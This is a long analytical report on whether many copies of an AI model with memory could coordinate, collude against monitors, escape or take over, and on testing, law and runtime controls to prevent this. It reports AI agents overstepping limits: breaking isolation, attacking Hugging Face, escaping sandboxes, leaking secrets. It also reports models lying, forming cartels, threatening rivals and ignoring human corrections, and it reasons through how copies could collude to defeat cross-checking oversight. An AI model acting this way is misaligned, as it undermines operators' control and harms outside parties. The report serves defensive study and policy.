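*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers that appeared within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain industries. It still considers an AI takeover plausible because it does not think a takeover would require that many.

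Copies may cooperate more easily than scientists do. Sotala expects them to misunderstand each other less because they use the same concepts. In the experiments described earlier, however, the gains depended heavily on the task, and groups did much worse than single agents when each step relied on the one before. Such uneven results fall well short of Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority across many general fields. But the tasks that groups did well included searching for security flaws, which is one of the skills an AI would need most in order to escape.

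### Will the copies have a common goal?

Bostrom defines a "copy clan" as a group of nearly identical programs that share a goal, and expects it to avoid the quarrels of human organisations. The definition does not establish that copies will share a goal. Sotala's "perfect co-operation" also depends on an assumption, that the minds lack self-interest.

Identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, because a goal can refer to the agent that has it. For example, two copies may each have the goal "pass my test", which makes them rivals if only one can pass. Instructions can also set copies against each other, as when three instances of one model sabotaged each other over which programming language to use.

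Copies may diverge further as they gain experience. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses this problem for emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains. A group of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could have a large economic and military advantage. To stop their values from drifting, each member could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

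Resetting the copies keeps their values the same but erases what each has learned. If every copy has its own memory, long-term memory therefore conflicts with a common goal. A shared memory could reduce this conflict by keeping the lessons when individual copies are reset or replaced.

A shared goal may also be temporary. The July agents had no lasting plan to attack Hugging Face, yet hundreds of them joined in within hours. Anderson expects groups that form in this way to tend towards ambitious goals. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to achieve it alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, the goals that require the most influence may also be the ones agents spread most actively.

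The recruitment argument has a gap, since an agent with a modest but impossible task also has a reason to look for help. Agents did this in July, and Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed because their aim remained unambitious. Anderson expects the effect to grow as models improve, because the agents that still get stuck will more often be attempting something very ambitious.

### Can developers prevent collusion?

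Copies may be unable to work together against their developers even if they have a reason to. The engineer Eric Drexler argued this in 2022, against a common assumption that very capable AIs would inevitably collude and that using one to check another would therefore be pointless.

Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when there are few participants, the plan can survive a few defectors, and the participants have similar histories and aims, communicate freely, and can observe each other over many rounds. Developers can create the opposite conditions by having some models propose answers and quite different models look for faults, restricting which models exchange messages, and giving each model a single question with no record of earlier ones. One honest critic may then be enough to expose a deception. Drexler claims only that developers can build some safe groups of AIs, not that every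 group would be safe.

The standard reply is that AIs much more capable than people would find a way to cooperate, perhaps one no designer had considered, if they all stood to gain. Drexler answers that nobody has given an explicit argument for this, and that it is a mistake to abandon a promising approach because of an intuition.

Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler. Suppose two copies are checking each other's work, and each has noticed the other cheating. Each can report the other or stay silent, and the table shows how many points one of them gets:

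| | Other copy stays silent | Other copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy stays silent** | 3 | 0 |
| **This copy reports** | 4 | 1 |

If a copy treats the other's choice as fixed, reporting always earns one more point than staying silent. But if two identical copies have the same information and respond to it in the same way, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 points each if both stay silent and 1 point each if both report, so a copy that takes this into account stays silent. Critics of Drexler's proposal point out that nobody knows how to make copies reliably treat each other as strangers.

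Drexler agrees that developers should often treat several copies as a single source of information, but thinks some restrictions would still work. Copies that can't exchange messages can't carry out a plan that depends on something only one of them has learned. Without a shared clock, they will struggle to act at the same moment. Developers can also rerun a copy from a saved state with different inputs, which makes it harder for the copy to keep up a lie. Often, developers don't need to use one copy to check another.

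The July attack met almost all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Nearly all of the agents ran on one model, the board let them communicate and watch each other, and the attack could go ahead even though most agents never took part. Only the large number of participants should have made collusion harder. The attack therefore doesn't refute Drexler, who would have set up the system very differently. But OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents apart, so the restrictions have to work in practice against agents trying to get around them.

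### Would people notice and stop them?

Separate copies have to communicate to coordinate, and a large group will leave many messages. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. A reader replied that warnings would unite people too, since almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover.

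The July attack partly supports both sides. Nobody at OpenAI was reading the agents' messages, but Hugging Face still locked the agents out without knowing whose they were. A group of agents that tried harder to hide from people might have lasted longer.

Karnofsky also doubts that switching off the servers would be enough. Copies might find human accomplices to rent other servers for them, or make it look as though they were still doing their normal work.

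In the Sable story, oversight fails mainly because Galvanic can't follow reasoning in vectors. This has little to do with long-term memory or the number of chips. If an AI reasons in words its developers can read, the story needs another explanation for why nobody notices, such as carelessness or too much text to review.

### One agent or many

To call a group "one agent" suggests that what one part learns guides the others, and that no part pursues its own aim at the group's expense. By that standard, copies can be connected in ways that call for quite different descriptions:

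| What the copies share | What each copy knows that the others don't | Can people read what passes between them? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Everything in its own session | Nothing passes | Many agents with the same habits |
| Weights and text notes | Anything it hasn't written down, or that the others haven't read | Yes, if they look | An organisation |
| Merged weight updates | Its current context and what it has learned since the last merge | Hardly | Close to one agent, if their instructions agree |

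Copies that share only their weights can't communicate with each other, but they may respond to the same event in the same way. It makes sense to treat them as one system when estimating the chance of a simultaneous failure, but as separate systems when assessing whether they could carry out a plan that needs a division of labour.

The July agents behaved like an organisation. They handed out assignments, and some risked their own tests for the group while others put their own tasks first.

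If copies merged their weight updates every hour, their weights would hold nearly the same knowledge, and it would be reasonable to describe them as one agent in that respect. That description might still be wrong about their goals, because each copy would keep its own instructions after merging, and copies with identical weights have already worked against each other when their instructions conflicted.

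Merging could reduce misalignment or spread it. If one copy in a thousand developed an unwanted goal, averaging would dilute it, just as it dilutes a useful discovery. If most copies developed the same unwanted goal, merging would pass it to all of them, and people would have no written note to find and delete.

Philosophers ask a related question about survival. Shulman cites Derek Parfit's view that what matters is psychological continuity, not being strictly the same person. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person would survive the destruction of their body if a machine built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. In that case, the copy replaces the original, whereas AI copies run side by side. For control, it also matters more whether a copy will give up its own task for the others, which researchers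 can test, than whether it is the same individual.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote Sable as a single mind spread across many chips, so a common goal is built into their story. Anyone arguing from separate copies has to explain why the copies would share a goal.

### What the argument needs

In the AI in Context retelling, Sable runs as many separate copies rather than as a single mind. It reasons in tokens, as current models do, and fine-tunes its own weights. The makers dropped long-term memory to keep a 40-minute video simple and to make the point that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough in design.

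The retelling is a good reason to think the argument doesn't depend on a unified mind. But without one, the separate copies would have to exchange information to coordinate, which would give people more to monitor. Their gains from working together would also probably be less even than Sable's.

It is less clear that the retelling removes long-term memory, because an AI that fine-tunes its own weights has persistent memory in the sense used here. An AI with no lasting memory would be much more limited. Its copies could still carry out an attack that fitted within their sessions, and the July agents' sessions lasted for days. But if a plan took months, each new copy would have to work it out again from the same weights. OpenAI's agents built new message boards after the company erased an old one, so this isn't impossible, but the new agents could not build on the old board's messages.

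The argument holds even if the developer does not run many copies. Karnofsky points out that a single AI that escaped could make its own copies on hacked or rented servers. In 2012 Sotala estimated that one digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers, assuming that future home computers would be a hundred times as powerful as those of the time. Today's leading models are too large to run easily on such machines. Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips, which would cost about $158,000 to $210,000 a year to rent at the prices given earlier. One such group of chips can run many instances, so an escaped model could start with a single group, but it would have to find a way to pay and a company willing to rent to it.

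## Testing a system with its memory and its copies before release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, and usually publish the results in a system card. A typical result describes one instance that starts with an empty memory, gets a fixed number of tokens and works on a single task. Customers may run the same model for many hours or have it coordinate many agents. At the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic showed the model coordinating more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A software developer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) left Claude Opus 5.5 working unattended overnight for over 18 hours.

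If a single agent with no memory misbehaves in a test, the developer learns something useful, because some customers will run the model that way. But if it behaves well, that is much weaker evidence of how a system with months of notes and thousands of instances will behave.

### What a fuller test varies

Memory is the hardest feature to reproduce. One method is Al-Tawaha and colleagues' trigger-probe protocol, which sends an agent the same messages as its memory grows. But building a realistic memory takes time. If six months of work amounts to 500 half-hour sessions, replaying them takes 250 hours, or more than ten days. Extra computers don't help, because each session starts with the notes from the previous one.

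Once the memory exists, testers can copy it for as many tests as they like. They can also use notes that an older model wrote, which is realistic because customers who switch models often keep their old notes. An empty memory may spoil a test by giving the model a clue that the situation is artificial, for example if the instructions describe an agent that has worked at a company since spring.

Testers need to try several numbers of instances, since Flint and colleagues found a preference that reversed only in groups of six or more. They also have to decide whether the agents can communicate, and with whom. In an experiment at the company AE Studio, reported in Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, coding agents had to fix a broken pricing service and keep a login token secret. On one forum, 24 other agents offered help in exchange for the token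 and for running an untrusted script. The coding agents posted the token in 15% of trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% with an ordinary help forum. The experiment came out of a hackathon, and most of the leaked tokens came from two of the nine models, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model. The comparison between the forums is still good, because the agents had the same job and instructions in both cases.

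The total computing power used in a test also matters. In the July attack, agents that OpenAI allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board, so a test with little computing power could have missed this behaviour.

The length of a test can independently affect its result. According to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表* (2026), about 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the language of the proof checker Lean. The same arrangement of agents running Opus 5.5 had completed 26% after 18 hours and little more after 30. A tester who assumed a steady pace from the first 18 hours would have wrongly predicted that Opus 5.5 would reach 43% by hour 30. A tester who saw it stall might have wrongly assumed that the next model would stall as well.

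### A test plan for one coding agent

For example, a company might want to use a coding agent on its payments software. The testers give the agent a copy of the software with 30 bugs. Fixing one of the bugs requires a password that the agent can read but that its instructions forbid it to use, so the agent should leave that bug and report the problem. The testers count the bugs fixed and note whether any agent used the password.

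Each run gets 20 million tokens in total, under one of six conditions:

| | Empty memory | Six months of notes |
|---|---|---|
| **One instance with 20 million tokens** | A | D |
| **20 separate instances with 1 million each** | B | E |
| **20 instances with 1 million each and a shared message board** | C | F |

The notes come from ordinary work on the same software, and some of them are out of date. Every instance in conditions D, E and F starts with its own copy of the notes.

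| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A with D | Whether the notes help a lone agent fix bugs, and whether they make it more likely to use the password |
| A with B | Whether 20 short attempts achieve more than one long one |
| B with C | What communication adds when the agents have no notes |
| E with F | What communication adds when they do |

Testers have to be careful when they compare A with B. If each short-lived instance has a 0.5% chance of using the password, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

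1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 9.5%

A higher rate in B than in A therefore doesn't mean that the agents have become less careful. Comparing B with C avoids this problem, because both have 20 instances.

Suppose an agent uses the password in 9.5% of runs in B, 10% in C, 18% in E and 30% in F. (These numbers are invented.) Communication then adds half a percentage point when the agents have no notes and 12 points when they do. This might happen because one agent finds an old note permitting the password for an earlier job and tells the others. The company would have missed the 12-point increase if it had tested memory only on single agents and communication only on agents without memory.

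To tell a real difference from chance, the testers need enough runs. For rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

runs per condition ≈ 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

For 18% and 30%, this gives about 195 runs per condition, or 1,170 for all six. A group of 20 counts as one run, because its members influence each other. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). A run with 18 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $112, and the whole plan about $131,000. With Fable 5.2, at the $8 and $40 listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),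 the plan would cost twice as much. The real bill would probably be lower, because agents resend much of the same text at every step and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input that its servers have saved.

Small differences take more runs to detect. If the notes raised a lone agent's rate from 2% to 4%, the testers would need about 1,140 runs for each of A and D.

Giving a group of agents the same total number of tokens as a single agent shows whether the group uses them better, but it can hide an advantage in speed. Anderson points out that attackers running many agents in parallel can do more before defenders respond. Testers should therefore also record how long each result took, and include some runs with as many agents as the company plans to use.

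### What developers test now

In August 2026 Anderson found that system cards included hardly any tests of groups of agents. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

That count is slightly too low. In November 2025 the card for Claude Opus 4.5 already included a search benchmark in which the model directed other Claude models, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025). In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a group of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and a single agent scored 83.73%. The company had corrected both scores after finding that agents had reached some answers by unintended routes. It reran the group on the affected questions but marked the single agent's answers wrong, which might account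 for up to a quarter of a percentage point of the gap. These are tests of capability, so they don't weaken Anderson's main complaint that developers rarely test how groups behave.

Vending-Bench Arena shows why such tests are worth running. In it, Claude models lied to competitors, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training meant to improve the models' business skills and resistance to hostile agents. When the company left out this training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

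Anthropic has since widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), which brings the tests closer to the conditions of the July attack. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the card for Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, and gives one part of the alignment chapter the heading "The Anti-Swarm". Anthropic therefore seems to have started reporting on swarms as an alignment issue, so Anderson's finding may already be somewhat out of date for the company.

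Progress on testing memory is harder to see. Anthropic compared how well Fable 5 played a card game with and without notes, but the experiments that found leaked passwords and overextended permissions appeared in research papers. A developer that can run a game both ways could run its safety tests the same way, without new methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. This is a sensible way to study the model itself. But a product's safeguards may make it safer than the bare model while its memory makes it less safe, and a test of the bare model can't show which effect is larger.

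Outside testers have less time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. An agent that runs for eight days would take up most of that access period, leaving little time to fix a faulty test and repeat it.

The newest models also seem harder to test. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the 3.1% rate doesn't predict how often a customer's agents will break out. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being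 tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists adversarial testing of several agents working together as a priority and describes multi-agent safety practice as still a subject of research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, identifies multi-agent evaluation as a gap. It also notes that developers add memory modules to improve a model's performance. If so, a test without memory can underestimate what the model can do.

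### What the law requires

Two American state laws and one European code set out what the largest developers should assess:

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Not named | Not named |
| Number of instances | Parallel running and interactions between AI systems appear among the sources of risk | Not named |
| Computing power during use | Named, both for tests and as a reason to reassess | Not named |
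| Internal use | Developers describe how they use the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models | Developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from it |

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it lets them choose the tests. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review their assessments when they decide to release a model or to use it extensively internally.

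The law covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including later fine-tuning. It does not count the computing power a developer uses to run copies. Continual learning would therefore add to a model's total, but keeping a folder of notes would not, even if the agent learned the same thing either way.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gaps. Neither law exempts memory or large groups of copies, and a developer could hardly leave a catastrophic risk it knew came from either one out of an honest assessment. But a developer that has never checked for such risks can publish a framework that seems complete without mentioning memory or large groups.

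The European code, which companies can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. It calls for testers to adjust computing power, scaffolding and tools to draw out a model's full abilities and to match how people will use it. A memory folder is part of the scaffolding, so testers following the code faithfully would include one whenever the product has one. The code also suggests at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, twice what METR had with Opus 5.5.

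### Thresholds when more computing power buys more capability

Companies link their safeguards to capability thresholds. A common form is that a model "can" do a certain dangerous task, which is incomplete if success depends on how much the user spends. Suppose an agent succeeds at the task once in 1,000 attempts, each costing $50. The number of independent attempts needed for a 50% chance of success is

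k = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 693

These attempts cost about $35,000, and with enough chips the operator can run them all in the time that one takes.

A threshold could therefore specify a budget and a deadline. For example, a model might cross the threshold if any system built on it has at least a 50% chance of completing the task within a week for less than $100,000. Testers could spend the money on a long run, a large group of copies or a well-stocked memory, whichever works best. They would still need to check that the attempts are independent and that the attacker could recognise a success.

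A threshold stated in money needs a margin because prices fall. Franzen reports Anthropic's estimate that typical work costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A cut of that size would reduce a cost of $35,000 to $21,000, even if the chance of success per attempt stayed the same.

A developer may answer that its own product will never allow 693 attempts at such a task. This is a fair reason for a higher threshold, provided the limit works. Such limits can fail, as when OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in July but did not.

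Another approach is to measure AI's effect in the real world. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of the company's own development. This measure includes the effects of all memory, copies and computing power without anyone having to list them. But it can detect a crossing only after it has happened, and the estimates are disputed. According to Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the newest model falls short, METR put the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three times. An estimate this uncertain and this close to two doesn't clearly establish whether the threshold has been crossed.

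Mynavi News reports that Anthropic also held back some of Fable 5.2's research abilities during training to keep them at the level of Opus 5.5. Limiting what one instance can do does not by itself limit what 1,000 instances can do together, so the company would need to test the group as well.

Whatever measure a developer uses, it should set the threshold in advance. In an exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had still not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that nobody outside the company knows what figure would have changed that judgment.

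### When an approved system gains a memory

A developer can change a product's memory without changing the model. Anthropic did not need new weights when it changed the timing of Claude's memory updates in August 2026. An assessment that covers only the weights will still appear valid after such a change.

The European code deals with this fairly well. Developers must update their risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because the model has gained tools or computing power, or its integration into other systems has changed materially. If the developer makes the change itself, it must update the report before the release. California requires a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model and lets developers explain how they decide what is substantial. A developer could reasonably conclude that adding a notes folder modifies the product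 and not the model.

Developers revise their assessments, though often because something has gone wrong. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The company may have meant larger models, but the same caution applies to larger groups of copies.

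A developer can avoid waiting for an incident by publishing the limits within which it tested the system, such as 90 days of notes, 50 agents and 100 million tokens. A product team that wants to exceed one of these limits would first have to repeat the relevant tests. Some changes should also require new tests even if the amount of stored text stays the same, such as letting several agents write to a memory that only one could use before, or updating the weights during use.

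### The objection from cost

Critics of fuller testing can point out that there are too many combinations to test. Five ages of memory, five group sizes, three forms of communication, four budgets and three running times make 900 conditions. Running each condition 195 times at $112 a run would cost about $20 million, or more if the larger groups got more tokens. Even then, the testers would have tried only a few of the possible memories, since every customer's notes are different. Fuller testing would also make people wait longer for a useful model.

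This is a convincing argument against testing everything, but a much weaker one against the six conditions above, which test whether results for a lone, fresh agent carry over. If they do, the developer can rely on its cheaper tests with more confidence, and if they don't, it knows where to spend the rest of its budget. The developer can also test the settings most customers will use, plus the largest group and the oldest memory the product allows. A problem might still appear only between these settings, as the reversal in groups of six shows.

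A better objection is that the methods are immature. Anthropic's comparison of agents searching for security flaws was hard to interpret because the two sets of agents searched different parts of the code, and a law that required a particular test might make a similar mistake mandatory. For now, lawmakers would do better to require developers to disclose the memory, number of instances and computing power they used in each test. Disclosure would take little effort and would let outsiders see which conditions nobody has tried.

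Developers can't reproduce some deployment conditions before release. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent from open environments where agents interact with unfamiliar agents. A developer can use stand-ins for those unfamiliar agents in testing, as AE Studio did with its forum of 24 agents, but it can't know whose agents its customers' agents will encounter.

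## Controls on memory and on many instances during use

Customers will create memories and groups of agents that nobody tested before release, so developers also need controls that work while a system is running. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control enforces the same rule every time, such as blocking all network connections that are not on a list. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that flags text resembling an attack, can be wrong. The brief recommends setting firm limits outside the model, where nothing in the agent's context can change them, and supplementing them with detectors.

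### From writing a note to deleting it

Suppose that on 12 January a manager called Priya tells her company's AI office assistant to charge her team's travel to project 4410 until the end of March, and the assistant saves this as a note. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems*, a guide for organisations that use agents, treats such a note both as sensitive data and as part of what controls the agent, because it can affect the agent's actions long after the conversation ends. The guide's controls cover most of the stages from saving the note to deleting it.

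Before the assistant saves anything, software checks that the request comes from someone authorised to make it and that the person meant to save it. Microsoft would keep passwords, payment details and government identification numbers out of memory, and would store facts about health or religion only if the user states them. Priya's instruction passes these checks. But the rules make an assistant less helpful. It is not allowed to infer from months of gluten-free lunch orders that someone has coeliac disease, so the person has to say so. A strict test of user intent would also have excluded the note about port 5433, because the coding agent learned that by itself.

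The check should also compare the note with the request. If the assistant writes only "charge travel to 4410", it has dropped the team and the end date. *The Memory Trap* found that this kind of mistake was common.

Next, the system labels the note with its source, creator, time and model version. If a document later turns out to be malicious, staff can find every note that came from it. Labels also help with honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

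A label would have distinguished the empty file from one with a real source. Reid and colleagues do not consider labelling a complete fix, and agents that ignored people's corrections might also have ignored a label. Labels barely reduce an assistant's usefulness, but the system has to preserve them whenever it summarises, and a summary of 50 sessions may need 50 labels.

Priya's note should be available only to her team's assistants. Microsoft separates memories by user, agent and organisation through access rules in ordinary software, and advises against relying on instructions to the model. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit instructions not to. Current models may do better, but an access rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment. However, separation also prevents agents from learning from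 each other. When one customer's agent finds a fix, another customer's agent has to find it again unless someone removes the private details and copies the lesson into a common file.

In February, the assistant retrieves the note when it books a train for Priya. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that memories can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent treats whatever it once stored as established knowledge. To prevent this, Microsoft uses software to check that each recalled memory is relevant, up to date and free of malicious instructions, and never lets a memory override safety rules. These checks slow down answers, and strict ones discard useful memories, as happened in *PersistBench*.

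The Frontier Model Forum discusses a simple rule against data theft that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Lasting memory makes this rule harder to apply because an agent may read an untrusted web page in one session and send an email in a later one. An operator would have to take into account everything that contributed to the memory, and many useful assistants would then break the rule.

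CaMeL, a design the Forum also describes, is more flexible. It turns the user's request into a short program and tracks the source of each piece of data while the program runs, so software can enforce rules about which data may go where. CaMeL probably works best when the agent can plan the task before it reads the data.

Priya's note should stop applying on 31 March. Microsoft's check at recall might catch that it has expired, but a fixed end date is simpler. Choosing a lifetime is harder for notes that don't come with one. A general limit of 90 days would keep Priya's note until 12 April, nearly two weeks too long, and would delete a note about a colleague's nut allergy on the same day. Asking people to renew their notes avoids this but interrupts them.

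People can also review memories directly. Microsoft recommends telling users when the system saves a memory, showing them which memories influenced an answer, and letting them edit or delete any entry. Priya can judge her own note better than a central team could, but she may stop reading the notices if they come too often. Central review quickly becomes expensive. If the assistants of 2,000 employees each save five notes a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each,

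2,000 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 seconds ≈ 56 hours

which is a day's work for seven people. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend sending only risky items to reviewers and setting a maximum load for each person. If the queue exceeds that load, the system slows or pauses some agents, so users wait longer. The company should also plant known errors in the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

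Deleting a false note may not be enough, because the system may have copied it elsewhere. Microsoft recommends logging every time the system creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, and tracking where its content has spread. Staff can then restore an earlier copy of the whole memory, which is quick but loses every good note made since. If all the content is labelled with its source, they can instead remove only what came from the bad source. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest temporarily suspending updates to memory, which lets the agent continue to work during an investigation but stops it from learning anything new.

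A detailed log that keeps the old text so that staff can restore it also keeps facts that users have asked the company to delete. Microsoft acknowledges this conflict between recovery and privacy but sets no retention period. A company could reasonably keep the text for a few weeks and the record of times and sources for longer.

### Limiting and identifying instances

A limit on the number of instances has to cover everything that a task starts. Suppose each agent may start five subagents, and these may do the same, down to four levels below the first agent. The total is

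1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

even though no agent has exceeded its limit of five. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings for the whole platform on the number of subagents, the rate of requests and the use of resources. Total computing power needs its own limit because ten agents that run for a week can do more than 100 that run for an hour. Low ceilings rule out some of the most impressive uses, such as the 1,000 agents that worked on a prototype operating system for eight days.

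If an operator stops a lead agent, its subagents may also keep running with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues propose that each agent pass a stop signal to everything it has started, and that every agent shut down after a set time in case the signal fails. A time limit can interrupt legitimate overnight work, so the system needs to save progress regularly.

Each instance should have its own identity, linked to a person or team accountable for it. An identity for the model is not enough, because thousands of instances may run on the same model. Separate identities let staff see which agent did what and withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others. But the Forum points out that common login standards assume a single user or program that behaves predictably, and that an agent that creates and directs other agents does not fit this assumption.

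Separate logins also need narrow permissions. After the first break-in to Artifactory, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs on July 5 and 6, but agents still built the next message board out of folder names. Reid and colleagues recommend giving a subagent fewer permissions than the agent that started it, and rechecking its authority before each sensitive action. Otherwise an agent may do something it lacks permission to do by asking an agent with more access. Repeated checks slow work down, and an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes have to stop and ask.

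Any service that one agent can write to and another can read from is a possible channel between them, even if its designers meant it for something else. An operator can make a package repository read-only, which prevents agents from saving packages they have built, or give each agent a separate copy, which takes more storage. OpenAI went further on July 20 by cutting off the research environment's access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

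An operator also needs to be able to stop every instance of a model, which can be hard, as OpenAI found in July. It began shutting down the hacking test on July 20. By July 23, staff had reported that all jobs using that family of research models were shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped another version. To stop every copy at once, a company needs a complete list of them, including experimental versions. If other companies run the model on their own servers, as they can with Kimi K3, the developer can't stop those copies.

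Stopping everything also ends the useful work of instances that have done nothing wrong. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the alarm is real:

stop if p > cost of stopping ÷ harm prevented

If a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in would do $5 million of damage, the operator should pause whenever the probability of a break-in is above 1%. A switch that can stop one type of task at a time makes pauses cheaper, so staff can use it on weaker evidence.

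### Patterns that no single session contains

A monitor can examine every instance and still miss what they are doing together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the spying campaign mentioned earlier, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Each task looked legitimate by itself, while the group's own software kept track of the campaign across sessions.

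Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. The company then took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It has since begun developing better ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions.

Linking sessions can reveal a pattern for a simple statistical reason. Suppose an unusual but harmless-looking step occurs in 1% of ordinary sessions. Finding it in one session means very little. In 1,000 linked sessions, however, the expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of

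√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

If 30 of the sessions contain the step, that is more than six standard deviations above the expected number, which almost never happens by chance alone. But this calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. A software update could cause hundreds of harmless agents to take the same unusual step on the same morning, so an alarm justifies an investigation but doesn't prove there was an attack.

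In an account of its safety work on long-running models, OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far in a session, instead of one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. This can catch a plan that unfolds over hundreds of steps in one session, but someone would still have to compare sessions to detect a plan divided among hundreds of short ones.

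To compare sessions, a company has to know which ones belong together and keep their records for long enough. This reduces users' privacy. A person might ask about a medical symptom in one session, a divorce lawyer in another and personal bankruptcy in a third. Each question reveals a little, but together they reveal a crisis that the person may have told nobody about.

*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the American think tank New America, raises the same concern about agents that carry information between services. Privacy law commonly requires companies to collect only the data they need and to use it only for a stated purpose. Both rules are hard to follow when a system combines information from many services. The brief adds that users often can't see what an agent has kept, let alone revoke it. Security monitoring makes this worse, because a company has good reasons not to show suspects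 its records about them.

A company can reduce the intrusion on privacy by linking only warning signs and basic facts such as times and accounts, and by letting staff read conversations only after an alarm, but it will miss patterns that appear only in the text. The Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an unsolved research problem.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack begins with network isolation. High-risk research jobs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, although some can use a controlled store of saved pages. The jobs run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer does not give them access to the internet. The company is also adding tripwires and using its own models to search for weaknesses.

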